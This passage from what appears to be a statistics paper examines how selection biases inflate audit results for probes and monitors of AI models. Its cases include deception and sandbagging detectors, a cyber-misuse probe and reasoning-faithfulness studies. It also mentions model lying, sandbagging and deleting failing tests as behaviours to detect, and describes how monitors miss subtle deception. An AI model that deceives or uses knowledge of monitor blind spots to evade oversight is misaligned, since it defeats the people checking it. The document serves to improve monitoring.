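| Odds ratio | 28 | 107 | 483 |
| Share caught at a 1% false positive rate | 37% | 44% | 55% |
| Precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

In the middle column, 69.15% of all concept-present passages score above 1.5 and 6.68% score below 0.5. The true positive rate is therefore 69.15 / (69.15 + 6.68), or 91%. The false positive rate is 1 minus that, or 9%, and the odds ratio is (69.15 / 6.68)², or 107. All three columns use the same probe. It will score every passage in deployment, so only the column for all passages shows how it will perform.

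Removing ambiguous cases or choosing easy negatives makes a passage's chance of selection depend on its score even within a class, so the selection probabilities no longer cancel as they do under case-control sampling. Weighting the remaining passages cannot recover the deleted ones.

Auditors usually delete passages because a labeller was unsure, without looking at the probe's score. The distortion then depends on whether the probe also separates those passages poorly. Suppose the labeller's scores follow the same two bell curves as the probe's, and the auditor deletes passages that the labeller scores between 0.5 and 1.5. If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated within each class, the probe's odds ratio stays at 28. It rises to 50 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 107 with a perfect correlation. Some correlation seems likely when the labeller is a language model, since it may rely on much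 the same evidence in the text as the probe.

Repeated sampling can also remove ambiguous cases. Tillman and Mossing's rule keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly five times out of five or incorrectly five times out of five. If a model's chance of answering correctly were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, this rule would discard two-thirds of them, mostly those with intermediate chances.

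### Severe cases and healthy controls

Ransohoff and Feinstein first described the spectrum effect in 1978, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). They observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. The 2016 paper gives the example of a pregnancy test tried at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who very likely isn't. The wider community also includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

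Their simulations hold the base rate constant by comparing two populations in which 20% of people in each have the disease. If severity has a single peak, so that many people are close to the diagnostic cut-off, the test has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. If severity has two well-separated peaks, the true positive rate is 98% and the false positive rate is 1%.

Case-control studies are especially prone to this problem. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a UCSF textbook chapter, explains that these studies tend to recruit people whose disease status is unusually clear, because they don't start with people whose status is unknown.

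Researchers measure the effect with the *relative diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds ratio in studies with a given design feature divided by the odds ratio in studies of the same test without that feature. In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues examined 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests and found a ratio of 3.0 (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that compared a diseased group with a separate control group.

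Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise on 487 other studies and split the case-control studies into two groups. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a ratio of 4.9, but the interval (0.6 to 37.3) includes no effect. Only five studies had this design, and they covered two tests. A laboratory test for bacterial infection looked far better than it should have, while a questionnaire about alcohol abuse showed a much smaller effect. The remaining 37 case-control studies had a ratio of 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4). That estimate is also imprecise, but it matches what the theory of case-control sampling predicts.

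Some recent medical evidence doesn't show the expected inflation. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that detect a bone disease of the hip, found an odds ratio of 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases. The two groups of studies tested different systems, so the type of control may not explain the gap. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), excluding four studies with controls not suspected of having the disease did not materially change the result. But the odds ratio for the other five studies has an interval from 69 to 1,130, which is too wide to rule out a threefold effect.

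The same mechanism applies to audits of AI models. Rutjes and her co-authors explain that severe cases are easier to detect, which raises the true positive rate, and that healthy controls produce fewer false positives. Testing a deception probe on obvious lies and small talk would have the same effects. The factors of 3.0 and 4.9 don't apply to these audits, because the inflation depends on how much of the range is missing. In the worked example above, the inflation factor ranged from 1 to 17.

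Another difference is that doctors can often settle an unclear case by waiting or by doing a more invasive test. An auditor may have no such option, for instance when a model misleads someone while playing a character. The auditor then can't restore the deleted case with its correct label.

### Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that the company Reflection AI trained on the activations of its model Beam. Their labelling procedure has an explicit rule for unclear cases:

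1. A language model divides each conversation, or *trace*, into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation.
2. For each chunk, a judge model works through a fixed graph of questions about the company's cyber policy. When it is uncertain, it asks more specific questions or follows both branches.
3. The chunk gets a label, harmful or harmless, only if every outcome the judge can reach agrees.
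4. A chunk without a label remains as context for later chunks, but it counts in neither the training loss nor the evaluation.

The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test set, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces.

This rule removes ambiguous cases, but it could have inflated the 93.1% detection rate only slightly, because just 99 of the 117,290 requests and pieces of assistance in the test set went without a label. Even if all 99 were harmful and the probe missed every one, the rate would fall only to 92.7%. Few audits publish the counts needed for this calculation.

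The labels can still be wrong even when so few cases are excluded. Alfano and colleagues read chunks that the probe had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, in traces with harm elsewhere, and many appeared to be harmful. If a judge gives a hard case a firm but wrong label, the case stays in the data and can make a probe look worse than it is.

The benign traces are also difficult to classify, which raises the false positive rate. Rutjes and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine, where leaving out clear-cut cases makes a test look worse. The table shows how often the probe flagged different kinds of benign material at the 5% setting.

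| Benign material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Test traces from the synthetic campaign | 2.48% |
| All benign test traces | 5.44% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests | 5.73% |
| Test traces from deployment | 6.93% |
| Test traces from the vendor Handshake | 9.64% |
| Test traces from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.30% |

The probe detected 94.1% of harmful test traces. If 1 session in 1,000 were harmful and the detection rate stayed the same, the probe's precision would be 1.7% using the false positive rate for all benign test traces, or 14% using the lower rate for coding sessions. The coding rate isn't necessarily the realistic one, since the probe flagged 6.93% of the benign traces that came from deployment. To choose a rate, an auditor has to know what the monitored traffic looks like.

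The contrast is larger for single chunks. The probe flagged 21.0% of harmless chunks in traces that also contained harm, but only 0.80% of chunks in wholly benign traces. Its overall false positive rate was 10.8%, which implies that about half of the harmless chunks came from traces containing harm. If only 1 in 1,000 harmless chunks came from such traces in deployment, the overall rate would be about 0.8%.

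### Deception probes on clear and unfamiliar cases

Several studies of deception probes use datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (*Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, 2025). In one of these datasets, Roleplaying, a model plays a character with a reason to lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that Apollo's logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

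In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used four of the datasets, with replies labeled honest, ambiguous or deceptive by GPT-4o. They removed the ambiguous replies, so their scores describe only replies that GPT-4o labeled honest or deceptive. Even on these, a probe trained on Roleplaying did not transfer well. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to separate honest from deceptive replies. Removing ambiguous replies can raise a probe's score, but it doesn't make up for training data that differ from the test data.

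Bajwa and Poesio found a similar drop with five probes on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on pairs of examples containing the same true fact with its last words cut off. In each pair, one example began with a system prompt for an honest assistant and the other with one for a deceptive assistant. The probes read only the fact. One test set consisted of held-out examples of this kind. In the other two, Roleplaying and AI Liar, the reply is also identical in both versions and only the background differs. The last column gives the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1% false positive rate, with Roleplaying and AI Liar pooled.

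| Probe | AUROC, same kind as training | AUROC, AI Liar | AUROC, Roleplaying | AUROC, pooled | Caught, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Difference of means, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.571 | 2.3% |
| Logistic, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 7.5% |
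| Logistic, learned attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.685 | 5.5% |

The familiar examples have no figure at a 1% false positive rate because that test set has fewer than 100 honest replies, so a single false alarm would exceed 1%. The pooled set has 398 honest replies, so about four of them determine the 1% threshold. The low detection rates are still believable, because if the scores of honest and deceptive replies followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.722 would put about 7% of deceptive replies above that threshold.

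The drop in these figures mainly reflects unfamiliar data, because AI Liar has the same structure as the training data and Roleplaying makes up most of the pool. The figures therefore don't measure the spectrum effect by itself. Model size may explain the gap between 0.706 and Apollo's 0.964 on Roleplaying, as Bajwa and Poesio suggest.

Their results on high-stakes situations come closer to a spectrum effect. They trained on pairs of low-stakes and high-stakes examples written by GPT-4o and tested on real conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, the logistic probe on all tokens caught 86.2% of high-stakes cases in the GPT-4o data and 5.1% in the real conversations. Stakes come in degrees, and GPT-4o's pairs probably contain fewer intermediate cases. But real conversations also differ in length and style, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from missing intermediate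 cases.

### A threshold set on unrelated chat

An auditor may set a deception probe's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, which is plentiful and almost all honest. This can be a mistake, depending on where the probe will run. Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for ordinary chat, 1 for honest replies in situations that can elicit lies, and 3 for lies.

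A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary chat and catches 75% of lies, but it also flags 9% of honest replies in tempting situations. If such situations make up 2% of honest traffic, the overall false positive rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 9.2%, or about 1.2%, which is close to the 1% measured on chat. If the probe monitors only agents under pressure to hide something, the rate is 9%. Lowering it to 1% would require a threshold of 3.33, which catches only 37% of lies.

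Auditors can reasonably use ordinary chat to estimate how many alarms a general monitor will raise. But ordinary chat gives little evidence that the probe can tell a lie from an honest answer to the same awkward question. To test that, auditors need honest replies from the situations in which models lie.

### Keeping unclear cases in the results

An easy test is useful for ruling out units, since one that can't separate blatant lies from small talk isn't worth further study. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, accept that spectrum effects can be an advantage early on, when researchers want to know whether a new test works at all. Leaving unclear cases out of training is also defensible, because their labels may be mostly noise, but leaving them out of the evaluation is harder to justify, since a deployed probe will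 have to score them.

The simplest remedy is to report unclear cases separately, stating how many there are and how often the unit fires on them. Readers can then work out how much these cases could change the result. For example, in an invented audit, the unit fires on 380 of 400 clear positives, 8 of 400 clear negatives and 90 of 200 unclear cases.

| Treatment of unclear cases | True positive rate | False positive rate | Odds ratio |
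|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95% | 2% | 931 |
| All counted as present | 78% | 2% | 177 |
| All counted as absent | 95% | 16% | 97 |
| All counted against the unit | 75% | 20% | 12 |
| All counted in the unit's favour | 96% | 2% | 1,475 |

Counting all the unclear cases as present, and then all as absent, is a useful check, but it doesn't give the widest possible range. The worst result comes from treating the 90 unclear cases on which the unit fires as negatives and the other 110 as positives. This pattern is unlikely, but it gives the only justified lower bound if nobody knows anything about the true labels. If a second group of experts can resolve a random sample of the unclear cases, the range narrows quickly.

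These bounds apply to the audit set's mix of cases, and unclear cases may be much more common in deployment. Suppose deployment has five unclear cases for every clear positive, and the unit still fires on 95% of clear positives and 45% of unclear cases. If all the unclear cases count as positives, the true positive rate is (0.95 + 5 × 0.45) / 6, or 53%.

Auditors can also report results by difficulty. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that the STARD guidelines for medical test studies already ask researchers to describe how severe the disease was among participants. An auditor with five labellers could give the true positive rate separately for passages that five, four or three of them judged to show the concept. For negatives, useful groups might be ordinary text, text on the same topic and near misses. With a false positive rate fₖ for each group, the deployment rate is

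f = Σ wₖfₖ

where wₖ is the group's share of concept-absent traffic. The auditor can estimate these shares from a random sample of deployment traffic. Sorting passages by topic takes far fewer of them than finding a rare concept does.

Drawing both classes from the same source is better still. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. They sampled cases and controls from that group, at ratios from 1:1 to 1:4, so their controls were people for whom a doctor might have ordered the test. For a deception probe, this would mean defining the conversations the probe will monitor, then taking both lies and honest replies from them, including the ones that are hard to label.

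## Selecting transcripts by what the model did

Auditors investigating an incident usually start from transcripts where the model did something wrong, because those are the ones somebody noticed. Researchers studying how a model solves a task tend to keep only the prompts it answered correctly. Both groups select on the model's output. Whether this distorts a measured link depends on what the auditor wants to link the unit to.

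Selecting transcripts by a behaviour is ordinary case-control sampling if the question is how a unit relates to that behaviour. For example, to test whether a feature fires when a coding agent deletes failing tests, an auditor could randomly draw 200 transcripts in which the agent deleted them and 200 in which it didn't. Because the behaviour is also the concept label, the true positive rate, the false positive rate, the odds ratio and the slopes of a correctly specified logistic probe all carry over to deployment, apart from sampling error. The auditor needs the second group to identify useless features, such as one that fires on every transcript and so has a true positive rate of 100%.

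Selecting transcripts by a behaviour can distort the measured link between the unit and something else, such as a property of the prompt, if both affect that behaviour.

### A link that exists only among flagged transcripts

Suppose an internal feature and pressure in the prompt (a threat to replace the model, say) are independent, and each is present in 20% of transcripts. Either one alone triggers an output that a monitor flags, and nothing else does. These are the counts for 10,000 transcripts:

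| | All: pressure | All: no pressure | Flagged: pressure | Flagged: no pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 400 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Feature inactive | 1,600 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 0 |

Across all transcripts, the feature is active in 20% of those with pressure and 20% of those without. Among flagged transcripts, it is active in 20% of those with pressure and 100% of those without. The phi correlation between feature and pressure is 0 across all transcripts and −0.80 among flagged ones. An auditor who read only the flagged transcripts could easily conclude that pressure switches the feature off.

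The flagged output is a *collider*, a variable with two causes. A flagged transcript without pressure must have had the other cause, so knowing about one cause gives information about the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's bias, after a Mayo Clinic statistician who described it in the 1940s. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with an earlier account, from 1921. An analyst could use this pattern to sort flagged transcripts by cause, but it doesn't hold in deployment.

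Didelez and colleagues explain that selecting on any later consequence of a collider has the same kind of effect as selecting on the collider itself. Here the collider is the model's output, so if users complain about some of the flagged outputs, a collection of complaints will also show a false link between the feature and pressure.

Selection can also hide a real link. In this second invented example, the feature really is more common under pressure, and the monitor's flags are less clear-cut.

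| Feature | Pressure | Transcripts | Share flagged | Flagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Present | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
| Active | Absent | 1,000 | 35% | 350 |
| Inactive | Present | 1,000 | 35% | 350 |
| Inactive | Absent | 7,000 | 2.5% | 175 |

In the full set, the feature is active in 50% of transcripts with pressure and 12.5% of those without, an odds ratio of 7. Among flagged transcripts, it is active in 67% of both groups, an odds ratio of 1. Each combination of pressure and feature activity has its own flagging rate, so keeping only flagged transcripts multiplies the odds ratio by (0.70 × 0.025) / (0.35 × 0.35), which is one-seventh. The odds ratio stays the same only when this factor equals 1.

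In both examples, a random sample of unflagged transcripts would solve the problem, provided the auditor weights each one by the inverse of the sampling rate. In the first example, sampling 64 of the 6,400 unflagged transcripts and giving each a weight of 100 would bring the correlation back to zero.

### Keeping only correct answers

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculated how much a faithfulness score changes when researchers drop the cases a model got wrong. Faithfulness here means that the reasoning a model writes out reflects the computation behind its answer. They gave models chains of arithmetic steps and, separately, the same chains with one intermediate value replaced. A program computed the right answer to each version.

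In their notation, C = 1 if the model answers the original task correctly, so C stands for correctness here instead of the concept. A = 1 if the model gives the right new answer after the edit, which they call compliance. The score on all cases is E[A], the average of A. The score on correctly answered cases alone is E[AC] / E[C], because AC equals 1 only when both are 1. The gap between the two is

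Δ = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that the average of a yes-or-no variable is its probability. The proof makes no assumption about how A and C are related.

For the model GLM-5.3, 299 of 1,000 cases were correct and compliant, 216 were correct only, 208 were compliant only, and 277 were neither. The covariance between correctness and compliance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379. Dividing it by 0.515, the share of cases that were correct, gives a gap of 7.4 percentage points between the compliance rate among correct cases (58.1%) and the rate among all cases (50.7%).

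| Model | Cases | Accuracy | Compliance, all cases | Compliance, correct cases | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

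Pooled over the four models, the odds of compliance were 1.70 times as high when the original answer was correct.

Pan and Pan describe two ways such a gap can arise. The first is difficulty confounding, where hard tasks lower both correctness and compliance, so keeping only the correct cases favors easier tasks. The second is collider bias, which can occur because a model can reach the right answer through its written reasoning or through a shortcut, such as a number in the prompt that reveals the answer. Among correct answers, a model that ignored its reasoning probably had a shortcut, so ignoring the reasoning and having a shortcut become linked in the same way as the feature and the pressure.

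To see how much of the gap went with difficulty, they grouped the tasks by D, the number of steps that could be edited, and split the covariance:

Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The first term compares groups, and the second measures what remains within them. For GLM-5.3, 42.8% of the gap lay between groups, with an interval from 27% to 69%. This share is a rough guide to the role of difficulty. With a different measure, based on how far the edit moved the right answer, the share was 26.6%. Compliance was higher on tasks with 11 editable steps than on tasks with 7, but reweighting the correct cases by number of steps reduced the gap by only 23% to 34%.

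The other 57.2% does not measure collider bias. The researchers found no shortcut use in their main runs, so they derived the collider path without observing it. Their detector could also have missed a model that silently used a correct hint, and 72% of the hints were correct. In a small separate test, they told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong. In all 12 cases that could show whether it did, the model used that value and answered incorrectly. A correctness filter would delete all 12, including one that would be especially useful for studying unfaithful reasoning, in which the model worked out the right value but gave the stated one as its answer.

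The study measures visible reasoning and answers, not activations. Its compliance score is close to a second accuracy score, because the model solves the edited task from scratch. A model that is good at a certain kind of sum tends to get both the original and edited versions right, so a positive gap was likely whether or not its written reasoning was faithful. This weakens the results as evidence about faithfulness, but the identity is algebraic, so it applies equally to activations.

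### The same identity for a unit

Let M be any number that an auditor averages over cases. For example, M = 1 when a unit and the concept label agree, meaning that the unit fires and the concept is present, or neither. With S as the selection variable, the gap between the average on selected cases and the average on all cases is

Δ = Cov(M, S) / P(S = 1) = P(S = 0) × (average of M on kept cases − average of M on dropped cases)

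The second form is often easier to use. It follows from writing the overall average as a weighted average of the kept and dropped cases.

Suppose the model answers 70% of prompts correctly, and the unit agrees with the concept label on 86% of those prompts and 66% of the rest. Overall agreement is 80%, but an auditor who keeps only the correctly answered prompts reports 86%. The formula gives this difference as 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. For a yes-or-no M, the gap cannot exceed the share of cases dropped, so a filter that removes 2% of cases shifts the score by at most two percentage points.

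That limit helps little when the auditor keeps only flagged cases, because the filter then removes most of the transcripts. Suppose an output monitor flags 20% of deceptive transcripts, and the auditor uses only those to estimate a probe's true positive rate. If the probe fires on 90% of the flagged transcripts and 52.5% of the others, its true positive rate across all deceptive transcripts is 60%, and the auditor overstates it by 30 points. This pattern is plausible because blatant deception is easier for both the monitor and the probe to detect. The audit set also excludes all the deception that the monitor misses, which is where a probe is most valuable.

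The identity applies to averages. A true positive rate is an average over cases where the concept is present, and precision is an average over cases where the unit fires, so an auditor has to apply the identity separately within each group. Correlations and odds ratios are not averages, so the auditor has to recalculate them from the whole two-by-two table.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example where the limit is informative. The experiment told models that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer, then tested whether that hint influenced the computation behind the model's later explanation. A table caption defines the usable items as those where the hint changed the answer and the explanation did not mention the hint. A model whose explanation draws on the hint is presumably more likely to mention it, so excluding explanations that do could remove evidence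 of the influence under study. But the three main models mentioned the hint in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of explanations, so the effect on a yes-or-no measure would be small. The study's own measure is graded, so a few extreme items could have a larger effect. Elsewhere the paper states that the internal analyses did not select on whether the explanation mentioned the hint. If so, the problem doesn't arise.

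### Studies that drop the model's errors

Correctness filters are common in interpretability research. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, and tested methods by copying activations from one prompt into another. In the part on locating single variables, they dropped every example where the model was wrong on the original prompt or any altered version used with it. Gemma-2-2B answered 65% of their addition problems correctly. If its errors on two versions of a problem were independent, the filter would keep 42% of pairs.

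*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a picture and its mirror image only if the model answers questions about both correctly, to avoid "confounds due to model errors". *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) removes any fact on which a model scores below a threshold in any of the tasks studied. This excludes facts that the model can use in one task but not another, and the model might well store those facts differently.

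These filters are reasonable for studying how a model succeeds. Mueller and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis generally makes sense only for a task the model can do, and suggest explaining failures as a possible extension. But auditors are mostly interested in failures, which a mechanism found in successes may not explain.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that researchers propose to explain how the model does a task. To test one, they replace the activations outside it and check whether the model's answers stay the same. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. In one standard version of the test, four circuits for this task reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct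 choices, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

The model is wrong on only 0.9% of these prompts, so an average can easily hide how poorly the circuit reproduces its errors. The hand-built circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors. By the identity, dropping the errors raises the circuit's score by only 0.7 points. A small selection gap therefore doesn't show that a finding holds on the dropped cases. Auditors should report results for correct choices and errors separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

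They also found some of the missing computations. Adding selected attention heads back at particular positions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. On some other tasks, the errors were less distinctive. Models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. One circuit in a Llama model that answered science questions agreed with the full model on 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors, and 46.7% of correct answers that were equally close calls. In the name task, agreement was still lower on errors than on equally close correct answers.

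A correctness filter can also affect which method looks best. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) looked for the part of a model's activations that carries its choice on multiple-choice science questions. They trained one version on the right answers and another on the model's own distribution over the options, then copied the relevant activations from one question to another.

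| Test | Trained on right answers | Trained on the model's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly answered pairs, scored against the right answer | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| Pairs whose source question the model got wrong, scored against the model's own answer | 72.1% | 85.9% |

The rows use different scoring rules, so selection alone doesn't explain the reversal. But the filter keeps only questions the model answers correctly, which removes those where its answer differs from the right one. Those questions best test whether a method has found what the model treats as true or merely what is true.

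### Labels for flagged transcripts only

Human review also selects transcripts. When a unit serves as a monitor, reviewers normally read the transcripts it flags and few of the others. Their labels give the unit's precision but almost no information about the cases it missed. If reviewers read only flagged transcripts, every real case they find is one the unit flagged, so its true positive rate appears to be 100%.

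Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because doctors tend to order the definitive test only for patients who have already tested positive on a cheaper one. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals in which 54% had the problem. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Let q be the share of all transcripts on which the unit fires, v₁ the share of labelled firing transcripts that contain the concept, and v₀ the same share for labelled silent transcripts. Then

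true positive rate = q·v₁ / [q·v₁ + (1 − q)·v₀]

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts. Reviewers label all 1,000 and a random 300 of the 9,000 silent ones.

| | Labelled: present | Labelled: absent | Estimated total: present | Estimated total: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 300 | 700 | 300 | 700 |
| Unit silent | 5 | 295 | 150 | 8,850 |

Among labelled transcripts, the true positive rate is 300 of 305, or 98%. The inverse weighting from the legal-language example corrects this by giving each labelled silent transcript a weight of 30. The true positive rate then falls to 300 of 450, or 67%, and the false positive rate falls from 70% to 7%. Precision and the odds ratio don't change.

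The estimate in that example depends on a few silent cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 86%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how unstable such corrected estimates can be. In their example, 40 of 400 patients with normal scans have biopsies. If five of the 40 have cancer, the corrected rate is 57%. With two it is 77%, with one 87%, and with none 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about the same range as in a fully verified study of 100 people.

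Rare concepts make this worse. In the running example, the unit fires on 5,085 of 100,000 deployment passages and catches 90 of the 100 real cases, leaving 10 among the 94,915 silent passages. An auditor who labels 1,000 random silent passages has a 90% chance of finding none of those 10, and the formula then gives a true positive rate of 100% instead of the correct 90%. If the auditor finds one, it stands for about 95 missed cases, and the estimate drops to 49%. Even to rule out a rate below 50%, the auditor would have to label about 3,200 silent passages and find no real cases.

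The correction also assumes that only the unit's output affects whether a silent transcript gets a label. If reviewers read silent transcripts because a user complained, they will find more real cases than a random sample would contain, and the corrected true positive rate will be too low. An auditor who recorded the complaints can apply the formula separately to transcripts with and without complaints, then add the estimated counts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a similar extension for patients given several screening tests, which would suit a developer who runs several monitors.

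A better plan is to decide in advance which silent transcripts to label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and having people check a sample from each group estimated its overall accuracy with little bias, even though the stated confidence was poorly calibrated. An auditor could group silent transcripts by how close the unit came to firing and label a larger share of the near misses, while still labelling some from the lowest group, as Pinterest does with low-risk posts.

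## When an audit finding carries over to deployment

A finding carries over to deployment if a case's chance of entering the audit set depended on the right variables. Statisticians have worked out the exact conditions, which differ for the three claims an audit can make. The same data can therefore support a claim that a link exists but no claim about alarms.

### When the odds ratio survives selection

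Let Z stand for any recorded facts about a case, such as its topic or length. Didelez and colleagues prove that selection leaves the odds ratio between unit and concept unchanged, among cases with the same Z, if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

S ⊥ C | (F, Z)  or  S ⊥ F | (C, Z)

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Under the left-hand condition, once the auditor knows Z and whether the unit fired, the concept label gives no further information about whether a case was selected. The right-hand condition swaps the unit and the concept, and case-control sampling satisfies it.

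The proof that either condition is enough takes one line of Bayes' rule. Let s(f, c) be the chance of selecting a case with F = f and C = c, for a fixed Z. Then

odds ratio in audit set = odds ratio in deployment × s(1,1) s(0,0) / [s(1,0) s(0,1)]

If selection depends on the concept but not the unit, then s(1,1) = s(0,1) and s(1,0) = s(0,0), so the terms in the last factor cancel. They also cancel if selection depends on the unit but not the concept. They did not cancel in the example where a monitor flagged transcripts for either an internal feature or pressure in the prompt, because selection depended on both the unit and the concept.

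The "only if" part, which Didelez and colleagues take from a 1978 result by Whittemore, uses a strict definition of "unchanged" that also requires the odds ratio to be the same among the cases left out. An auditor who doesn't need this has slightly more freedom. Suppose the auditor keeps all firing passages and a tenth of the silent ones, then, from what remains, keeps all passages with the concept and a hundredth of those without. Selection depends on both variables, but the factor is (1 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.1) = 1, so the audit set still gives the right odds ratio.

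A companion theorem covers the claim that a link exists at all. It applies to a graded activation x as well as to a yes-or-no unit. If either condition holds with x in place of F, then

C ⊥ x | Z in deployment exactly when C ⊥ x | (Z, S = 1)

Suppose selection depends only on the label and Z. Then, among cases with the same label and Z, activations have the same distribution in the audit set as in deployment. If this distribution differs between the two labels in one population, it also differs in the other. The auditor can therefore use any valid test of association on the audit set, and needs neither the base rate nor a model of how activations relate to the concept.

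### Why matching variables stay in the analysis

Auditors often match concept-present and concept-absent passages on length or format to stop a probe from using those cues. Whether a passage is selected then depends on the matching variable as well as the concept, so the condition S ⊥ F | (C, Z) generally holds only if Z includes the matching variable.

In this invented audit, the unit responds to both the concept and length, and the auditor has matched the classes on length.

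| | Long, present | Long, absent | Short, present | Short, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Share on which the unit fires | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The odds ratio is 9 among long passages and 9 among short ones. Across all passages in the matched audit, the unit fires on 70% of concept-present passages and 30% of the others, so the odds ratio ignoring length is 5.4. Now suppose that in deployment half of the concept-present passages are long but only a tenth of the others are. The unit then fires on 70% and 14%, and the odds ratio ignoring length is 14.3. The audit's 5.4 is therefore wrong for deployment whether or not the comparison accounts for length. The 9 is right for passages of the same length, and an auditor who knows what share of each class is long in deployment can also calculate the 14.3.

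Didelez and colleagues show that a matching variable may have to stay in the analysis even if it is unrelated to the exposure in the population. If the matching variable and the exposure both affect the outcome, sampling on the outcome can link them, because the outcome is then a collider. Their example is a case-control study of hormone replacement therapy and transient cerebral ischaemia, a temporary loss of blood supply to the brain, with controls matched by age. Compared with women who had never used the therapy, former users had an odds ratio of 1.90 and current users of oestrogen alone had one of 2.07. Under the assumptions of their model, the analysis could leave out occupation but had to keep age.

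A study that matches participants on age can't estimate how age relates to a disease. Similarly, an audit that matches replies on length can't show whether deceptive replies tend to be longer.

### What outside data can supply

An alarm's precision, P(C = 1 | F = 1), is harder to recover than an odds ratio. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove that an investigator can recover P(C | F) from selected data alone if and only if S ⊥ C | F, where S indicates selection into the dataset. Case-control sampling violates this condition because it selects examples according to C.

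The running example shows why a better estimator could not help. Its audit set contains 450 true alarms, 25 false alarms, 50 misses and 475 correct silences. An auditor would get these counts by sampling at random from a deployment with a base rate of 50%, where precision is 94.7%, or by rebalancing data from a deployment with a base rate of 0.1%, where precision is 1.8%. Because the audit set would be identical in both cases, no calculation from it could show which deployment it came from, however large the set.

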